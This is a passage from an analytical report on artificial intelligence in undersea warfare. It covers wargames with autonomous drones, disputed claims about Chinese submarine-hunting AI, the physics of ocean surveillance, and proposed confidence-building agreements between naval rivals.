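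This episode is hard to reconcile with the conclusion by Garlauskas and his contributors that the drones' unclear nationality is an advantage because it limits the risk of escalation. That may be true of drones that only watch. In the game, China's forces destroyed American drones without much fear of the consequences, and the losses did not provoke the United States as the loss of a crewed submarine might have. But once a warship had been sunk, the unclear origin of the weapon did not restrain China's team at all. The American team acknowledged in its account that ambiguity was less useful once China's players assumed the drones were American.

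The drones helped but were not decisive. In the narrow, shallow Taiwan Strait, China destroyed them faster than replacements could arrive. In the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, swarms of them sank Chinese ships. These outcomes depended on the control team's rulings and on capabilities the organisers assumed, because nobody has yet used such drones in large numbers or in combat.

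The game also did not require players to work out how anyone would authorise a drone to attack by itself, or what would happen if it chose the wrong ship. The report's technical chapter explains why such a mistake could easily happen. A small drone has a small sonar, cannot easily measure distance, and views its surroundings from a mast about a metre high in seas where swells of one to two metres are common. Off a busy Chinese coast, it would detect many possible targets and have little means of telling them apart.

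Albacore, a company that develops underwater drones, paid for the game and gave technical advice, but its staff did not help write the report. The conclusion that drones would not be decisive is somewhat more believable because a drone manufacturer would prefer a more favourable one.

### Were the players cautious?

The table compares the games by what the players had reason to doubt. It leaves out RAND's, where the findings are about speed.

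| Game | What players had reason to doubt | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Hoover | The accuracy of their own AI weapon and the training of its crew | No detectable change in their orders |
| Later Hoover game | Whether their own AI weapon would work in combat | Switched it on but required human approval |
| CSIS | How capable a rival's AI was | Wanted more diplomacy and surveillance, but made similar choices |
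| CNAS and Hoover | How a rival's drones would behave | Favoured safety rules for their own drones, whatever China did |
| Aquatic Tiger | Who had sunk a frigate | Assumed the main rival was involved and escalated |

Players seem to have been cautious about letting a machine fire, but there is little sign that they became more cautious when the machine performed worse. Their caution is partly reassuring, because a navy that always requires human approval has some protection even if its accuracy figures are wrong. But the same players might use a bad system as readily as a good one, provided that a person has to approve firing.

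Uncertainty about a rival had less consistent effects. It led to talks and rules when players had time and nobody had died. In Aquatic Tiger, where a warship had just sunk, China's team assumed the most threatening plausible explanation. One game is not enough to establish that this is typical, but a doubtful sonar contact or an unexplained explosion could lead to war in this way.

### How much wargames can prove

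Critics of wargames often point to the small number of games. Aquatic Tiger was played only once, and another group of players might have waited for an investigation into the sinking. Some organisers acknowledge this limit. CSIS ran a different set of exercises eight times with nearly 150 people, and its *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* says CSIS did not design them to produce replicable, measurable results.

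According to a defence of such games in War on the Rocks, a game played once or twice is valuable for how players reach their decisions as well as for what they decide. That fairly describes Aquatic Tiger, which shows a believable route from an unexplained sinking to a blockade, but not how likely that route is.

Larger games can answer more of the criticism. Another article in War on the Rocks calls for games designed like scientific experiments and run often enough to test whether a difference is significant. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to study whether uncertainty about cyber weapons and nuclear forces leads to attack or restraint, so experiments on that scale are possible. They are also expensive. The 190 teams in the earlier calculation would need more than 800 experts, based on the Stanford experiment's average of four or five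 people per team.

The scripted accidents are a separate problem, because a fixed script cannot show whether caution works. In the Stanford experiment, the researchers scripted the AI weapon's killing of fishermen. In CSIS's game, Purple escalated whatever Green did, and would have attacked even if a Green player had found the perfect conciliatory message. Organisers have a good reason to use a script, since they can compare teams only if all the teams face the same events. The script also could not affect the Stanford teams' first decision, because they made it before they heard of any accident.

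The objection that nobody in a wargame can die is harder to answer. War on the Rocks reasonably points out that players, unlike survey respondents, at least have to live with the results of their decisions within the game. The Stanford teams also behaved fairly consistently. Of those that chose aggressive orders in the first half, 94 per cent chose aggressive actions in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that had chosen orders meant to calm the crisis. This suggests that their choices were not arbitrary, though the researchers defined aggression broadly enough to include gathering foreign intelligence.

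Consistent players may still behave differently when the danger is real. Wylie and Mackie's sonar operators seem to have done better when they thought the data were real. Fear and exhaustion can have the opposite effect, as they seem to have had on the captain of B-59, so it is unclear whether wargames played in a calm conference room overstate or understate how well people would perform in real danger.

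The choice of players adds to this uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American point of view, and Americans played the Chinese leaders in both Keating's game and Aquatic Tiger. American officials who expect China to assume the worst will play China that way, and a game in Washington cannot test whether they are right.

Most of the players also made policy by choosing rules for using force, whereas officers at sea may have to judge one contact in a few minutes. None of these games gave a player a sonar alert, an uncertain classifier and little time to act.

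Organisers could build such a game without much new technology. Half the crews would receive the classifier's measured false alarm rate, and the other half only its maker's assurance that it worked well. False alerts would occur at random at the measured rate, so the organisers would not have to script an accident. If the crews given only the assurance attacked more harmless contacts, or ignored more real submarines, the difference would show the effect of doubt about the system.

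## Arguments about what rivals believe of each other's undersea AI

A navy can test its own software but has to judge a rival's from outside. That judgement matters most when it concerns nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all keep nuclear missiles on submarines, which could retaliate after a surprise attack because the attacker would not know where they were. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. If a government believes a rival's AI can find its missile submarines, it may act on that belief whether or not the AI works.

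### How doubt about a rival's software could be dangerous

The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can count the quality of software as they count ships.
2. A navy that proves its software works also helps the rival defeat it.
3. Rivals therefore rely on each other's claims, and on guesses.
4. A state that overestimates a rival's software may fear for its missile submarines and loosen control of its nuclear forces.
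5. A state that underestimates it may take risks near the rival's sensors.

Satellite photographs can reveal a new destroyer, but not a software update to a patrol aircraft. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that the shift towards software could make relative military strength harder to judge, and miscalculation more likely. Estimates may also go out of date quickly, since Lockheed says it can retrain SensorMAX in under five minutes. The problem partly predates AI, because photographs never showed how skilled a rival's sonar operators were. CNAS also considers the opposite possibility, that AI will help governments judge each other's forces more accurately. Unlike a ship, software is easy to copy. A navy that stole a rival's classifier could test it on recordings of its own submarines, which the rival may lack, and might then know the classifier's weaknesses better than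 the rival does.

A navy that proves it can track a rival's submarines can help the rival hide them. To show that it can track a rival's newest submarine, a navy could publish the submarine's positions over the past month. The rival could check them against its own logs, but it could also work out which sensors had been in range, look for the noise that revealed the submarine, and change its routes. A missile test reveals less, because watching a missile hit its target does little to help a rival stop the next one. A navy can announce a system without proving that it works, as Britain did with Atlantic Bastion, but a navy with a poor system could make the same announcement.

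Even specialists therefore have little evidence. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, calls conclusions about China's new undersea technology tentative because so little information is public. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. Kirchberger (2023), in earlier testimony, notes that submarines need data on the seabed, salinity and temperature that civilian oceanographers also collect. An analyst who watches a research ship collect such data cannot tell whether the data will be used to train a submarine detector. Similarly, a submarine crew that is not chased cannot tell whether the rival missed the submarine or followed it quietly to hide its ability to detect it.

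Overestimating a rival's ability to find submarines could frighten a government. Suppose it has five missile submarines at sea and thinks the rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, independently. It can then be 97 per cent sure that at least one would survive. If it thinks the rival's chance is 95 per cent, its confidence falls to 23 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is probably too high, because a breakthrough that exposed one submarine would tend to expose the others. Britain and France have only four missile submarines each and cannot keep all of them at sea, so they would be less confident at the same odds.

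Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how a state that lost confidence in its submarines might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, before it lost the ability to retaliate. Horowitz adds that a state that feared a very fast defeat might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive, or give commanders advance authority to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system partly resembled advance authority of this kind. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders, though historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

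Underestimating a rival's system creates a different danger. A captain who thinks a seabed network is mostly publicity may pass close to it and then face hunters overhead, as the crew of B-59 did. The network's owner can also overrate it. Horowitz warns that armed forces may take more chances in a crisis if they believe AI has given them a surveillance advantage.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that fear leads a government to loosen control of its nuclear weapons. A frightened government can also build quieter submarines, send more of them to sea or rely more on land-based missiles. These responses are slow and expensive, but they don't require the government to trust a junior officer or a computer with a nuclear weapon. They would do little for a government that became frightened during a crisis.

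### The study behind the 5 per cent figure

In August 2025 engineers led by Meng Hao, of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published in the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. The study reached foreign readers through the South China Morning Post a month later. Chen reported in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that only one submarine in 20 would be likely to escape detection and attack.

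The system combines data from sonobuoys, underwater sensors and radar with temperature and salinity measurements to build a live picture of the water and advise the crew where to search. It is also supposed to cope with a submarine that zigzags, lies still or releases decoys. heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* adds that a voice assistant would give the crew instructions in plain language.

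All the published results come from computer simulations. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system found its target about 95 per cent of the time in these simulations. The press reports describe no sea trial. They also omit the false alarm rate, how noisy the simulated submarine was, how many sonobuoys the helicopter had and how large an area it searched.

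The size of the search area could matter most. An hour after its last detection, a submarine moving at 10 knots can be anywhere within about 1,100 square kilometres. After a day, the area is about 620,000 square kilometres, larger than France. A helicopter institute would naturally study the hunt that follows a recent contact. Even a 95 per cent success rate in that hunt would reveal little about the chance of finding a missile submarine that nobody has heard for weeks.

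A simulation also contains only the tricks its designers thought of, and a real captain can try others, in water that does not match the model. If the engineers trained and tested the software against the same kinds of zigzag and decoy, its success may partly reflect familiarity, much as data leakage inflated the scores of ship classifiers.

News reports turned the result into several different claims. DW reported that the AI found 95 per cent of targets. Chen gave submarines a 5 per cent chance of escaping both detection and attack, which would match DW's figure only if every attack succeeded. If half the attacks failed, more than half the submarines would survive. heise online applied the 5 per cent to submarines that the AI had already located, which would mean that about 10 per cent survived overall, including those it never found. The subheading on Chen's article reversed the figure,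 claiming that the technology would stop one submarine in 20 from escaping. An official in another capital who saw only the headlines could easily have been misled about the result.

Analysts were sceptical of the study. DW suggested that it could be read as psychological warfare, in which a country advertises its superiority to discourage opponents. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful by sorting data from many sensors, but that a fully networked system seemed optimistic for now because the underwater environment is so complex. Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* also treated the study as partly strategic communication and called the system's real performance uncertain.

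A bluff is possible, but the reports can be explained without one. Engineers everywhere publish promising simulations, and a Chinese-language technical journal is an odd place to start a campaign aimed at foreign governments. An honest simulation can also be useful propaganda once a newspaper reports it. Publication is weak evidence that the navy did not yet have such a system, since a navy that could find 95 per cent of submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.

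The study could still have consequences. Army Recognition expects that nuclear powers might have to spend more on countermeasures, including disabling detection networks before they are ready. A government that believed the 5 per cent figure might attack a network that would never have worked.

Other Chinese figures are just as hard to interpret. Asianet Newsable, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that researchers from China's navy and its state shipbuilder had built AI that distinguishes real targets from decoys with 92.2 per cent accuracy. If the software recognised submarines and decoys equally well, and a torpedo met four decoys for every submarine, about a quarter of the contacts labelled as real would be decoys.

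### Will AI make the sea transparent?

People who expect the sea to become transparent point to more sensors, better sensors and software that combines their data. China's "Transparent Ocean" programme includes all three. Horowitz describes its planned layers as cabled sensors on the seabed, buoys that relay data, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". China is still researching and prototyping the sensors and software, but it has money, and the waters it most wants to watch are close to home.

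Software can extend a sensor's range. Where sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a classifier that can recognise sounds a quarter as intense at most doubles the range. With double the range, a navy needs a quarter as many sensors to cover the same area. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project that tried to train software to track targets better than people can.

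Other sensors do not depend on sound. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the distortion passes from water into air almost unchanged, so an aircraft can detect even a silent submarine. In April 2025 Chinese researchers published a test of a very sensitive quantum magnetic sensor carried by a drone. But the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range (5 kilometres instead of 500 metres, for example), and then only if waves, rocks and the drone itself do not hide the signal. Horowitz told the commission that China would need a huge network of such sensors in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea.

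The main argument on the other side is about the size of the ocean. Suppose a hydrophone can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away. A single-line barrier across a gap 1,000 kilometres wide needs at least 50 hydrophones. Covering 10 million square kilometres of open ocean, about 6 per cent of the Pacific, takes at least 32,000. If the submarine's builders make it quiet enough to halve the range, the barrier needs 100 hydrophones and the open ocean about 127,000. Quieting therefore weakens a network covering the open ocean much more than it weakens a barrier.

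A barrier detects a submarine only as it crosses. At 5 knots, it could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of that point a day later. To attack it, a navy has to keep track of it, pass its position to a weapon and get the weapon there in time. Underwater drones could follow it, but their small batteries and slow acoustic links would make that difficult. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now".

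Anyone planning a disarming strike would also have to find all the missile submarines at about the same time, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

Submarine crews will respond as well. They can move more quietly, release decoys, choose noisier water or stay away from known sensors, and their navy can jam or damage a network. AI can also help vessels avoid detection. Wong, in *PLA Navy drill uses AI to trim warship's magnetic field*, reports that the Chinese navy used AI in an exercise to reduce a ship's magnetism. State media said this made the process 60 per cent more efficient, which does not mean the magnetic field became 60 per cent weaker.

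The physics supports the sceptics in the open ocean, at least for missile submarines that can stay far from shore. Even modest improvements in AI are likely to make straits and coastal waters more dangerous for submarines, though not equally for every country. DW reports that Chinese missile submarines leave from bases on Hainan, in shallow water where enemy sensors can easily find them. According to Horowitz, the Chinese navy's internal documents already describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance. An American claim about AI could therefore cause more alarm in Beijing than a similar Chinese claim would in Washington.

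### Horowitz's case that doubt can lead to caution

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that a nuclear power's use of AI depends on how secure it thinks its second-strike forces are. Automating nuclear warning or launch systems adds a risk of accidents and gains little for a state confident it can retaliate, but a state that fears losing all its nuclear forces in a surprise attack has more reason to accept that risk. Russia's interest in Poseidon, the nuclear-armed torpedo, fits this pattern. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted.

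Horowitz thinks doubt about AI can make leaders more careful, because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control them. American officials have been wary of AI in nuclear command for this reason, and in its 2022 nuclear review the US government promised to keep a human in the loop. According to Horowitz's testimony, a navy may also be cautious and keep its distance if it doesn't know where a rival's underwater vehicles are or what they carry.

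Horowitz describes three periods in people's trust of a new technology. At first they expect too much and trust it too readily. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. The first period is the most dangerous, and an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick shows why. People who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people who had none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

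This is a theory, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. The theory also depends on how fast AI improves. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, that an algorithm able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away. AI was doing such research by 2026, so algorithms have improved much faster than many experts expected. However, better algorithms do not enlarge a drone's battery or make sound travel faster in water.

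### What would show which argument is right

Both arguments imply that a state that fears for its second-strike forces will take more risks. They differ on whether doubt about a rival's AI is enough to create that fear, and on what a state does while it is unsure. Comparing secure countries with insecure ones cannot settle this, because both arguments imply that Russia or North Korea will automate more than the United States. A better test would follow one state before and after it hears a new claim about a rival's undersea AI.

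| Event | If doubt leads to risk-taking | If doubt leads to caution |
|---|---|---|
| A rival claims it can find missile submarines | Commanders get earlier authority to launch, or warning becomes more automatic | The navy works on quieter submarines, and launch rules stay the same |
| A rival announces a seabed network of unknown quality | Submarines come close to test it, or someone sabotages it | Submarines avoid it |
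| Something explodes under water in a crisis | The government assumes an attack and responds | The government asks questions and waits |

The evidence from China on the first event is mixed. China's navy thinks its submarines are vulnerable, and Horowitz says the navy tolerates more risk than the US Navy in deploying imperfect uncrewed systems, which fits the argument for danger. But in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, which fits the argument for caution. China also has nuclear missiles on land, so it may fear for its submarines without fearing for its whole deterrent.

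Britain could learn something about the second event from Atlantic Net, which the Royal Navy announced long before it was due to start operating. If Russian submarines change their routes before then, the announcement is a more likely cause than the sensors. To notice the change, British officials would need to detect enough submarines by other means, and they would have to allow for other possible causes, such as the war in Ukraine. They would probably keep the result secret.

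On the third point, the wargames suggest that people with time to think choose diplomacy, while players who had just lost a frigate assumed the worst. This limited evidence most plausibly means that doubt makes governments careful about nuclear launch and about buying unproven systems, but less careful once a crisis has begun. Horowitz's argument is stronger for nuclear command than for ordinary submarine hunting, because a government can leave every nuclear decision to humans while its conventional navy uses AI to track a rival's missile submarines. Barry Posen warned of this kind of danger in the 1980s, and a promise of human control over launch does not remove it.

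### Agreements that could reduce the doubt

Rivals take confidence-building measures, such as sharing information, announcing movements and agreeing on rules of behaviour, to avoid a war that neither wants. The table shows which doubt each of the main proposals could reduce.

| Measure | Doubt it could reduce | What a rival could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters between autonomous craft | What a craft will do, and whether its owner intended it | The craft's programming, and most of what it does under water |
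| Notice of deployments | Whose craft is in the area and why | Whether there are others |
| Joint reliability tests | How often the software makes mistakes | Whether the navy uses the version it tested |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Whether a state accepts basic safety principles | Whether it follows them |

The usual model for the first is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave ships ways to signal the presence of submarines, and required regular meetings between the two sides. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, though only mildly. CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous craft, possibly with a hotline for incidents. The main advantage of such an agreement is that a rival can see whether a drone boat obeys the rules without seeing its code.

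That advantage mostly disappears under water, where the rival may not see the vehicle at all. Before the First World War, the rules for attacking merchant ships also suited surface vessels. A submarine that obeyed them had to surface and expose itself to attack, so navies soon abandoned the rules. A rule that made an underwater drone broadcast its position would probably fail for the same reason. Rules that put a navy at little disadvantage, such as keeping a set distance from crewed ships, are more likely to last.

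CNAS also suggests that a state could declare that its autonomous craft will never shoot first but will always shoot back. This could work if a craft can recognize an attack. The captain of B-59 could not tell signals from an attack, and software that made the same mistake would fire first while following the rule.

Giving notice of deployments is most practical for craft that a navy does not need to hide, such as vehicles that survey cables or guard a port. Notice might have prevented some confusion over the American drone that China seized in 2016. No navy is likely to announce that it is following a missile submarine. CNAS proposes marking craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, but a navy could mark them falsely, and paint would not be visible on a vehicle 200 metres down.

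Reliability tests would reduce doubt about accidents. Two navies could agree on a standard, or compare their classifiers' false alarm rates on the same public recordings. But neither could be sure that the other had tested the software it actually uses, especially if a crew can replace the model in minutes. CNAS points out that better testing would also make the rival's weapons more effective. More reliable software on the rival's side is probably safer for everyone when it defends ports, but a navy fears reliable software that hunts its missile submarines.

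The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, has gone further than any other measure. It sets out shared principles but does not provide for inspections. Horowitz counts 60 countries that have endorsed it, but China and Russia had not done so by late 2024. It may improve the practices of the countries that endorsed it, but most of them are not each other's rivals at sea.

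None of these measures deals directly with governments' fears for their missile submarines. CNAS's idea of closing areas to autonomous craft would come closest if governments applied it to the waters where missile submarines patrol. But each government would have to reveal roughly where its submarines go, accept limits on its own navy in open water and trust the others not to cheat underwater. Small areas near each side's home ports might be easier to agree on, though hunters also have the best chance of picking up a submarine's trail there.

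By early December 2026 no government appears to have signed an agreement on autonomous incidents at sea. In Horowitz's article, such an agreement is still a proposal that could build on existing American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents. The two countries already have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters between their ships and aircraft, but dangerous encounters have continued. There is some Chinese interest in the idea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended in 2020 that the two countries use the 1972 agreement as a model for military AI. Academics from both countries also discuss AI safety in unofficial meetings, where they can explore ideas without committing their governments.
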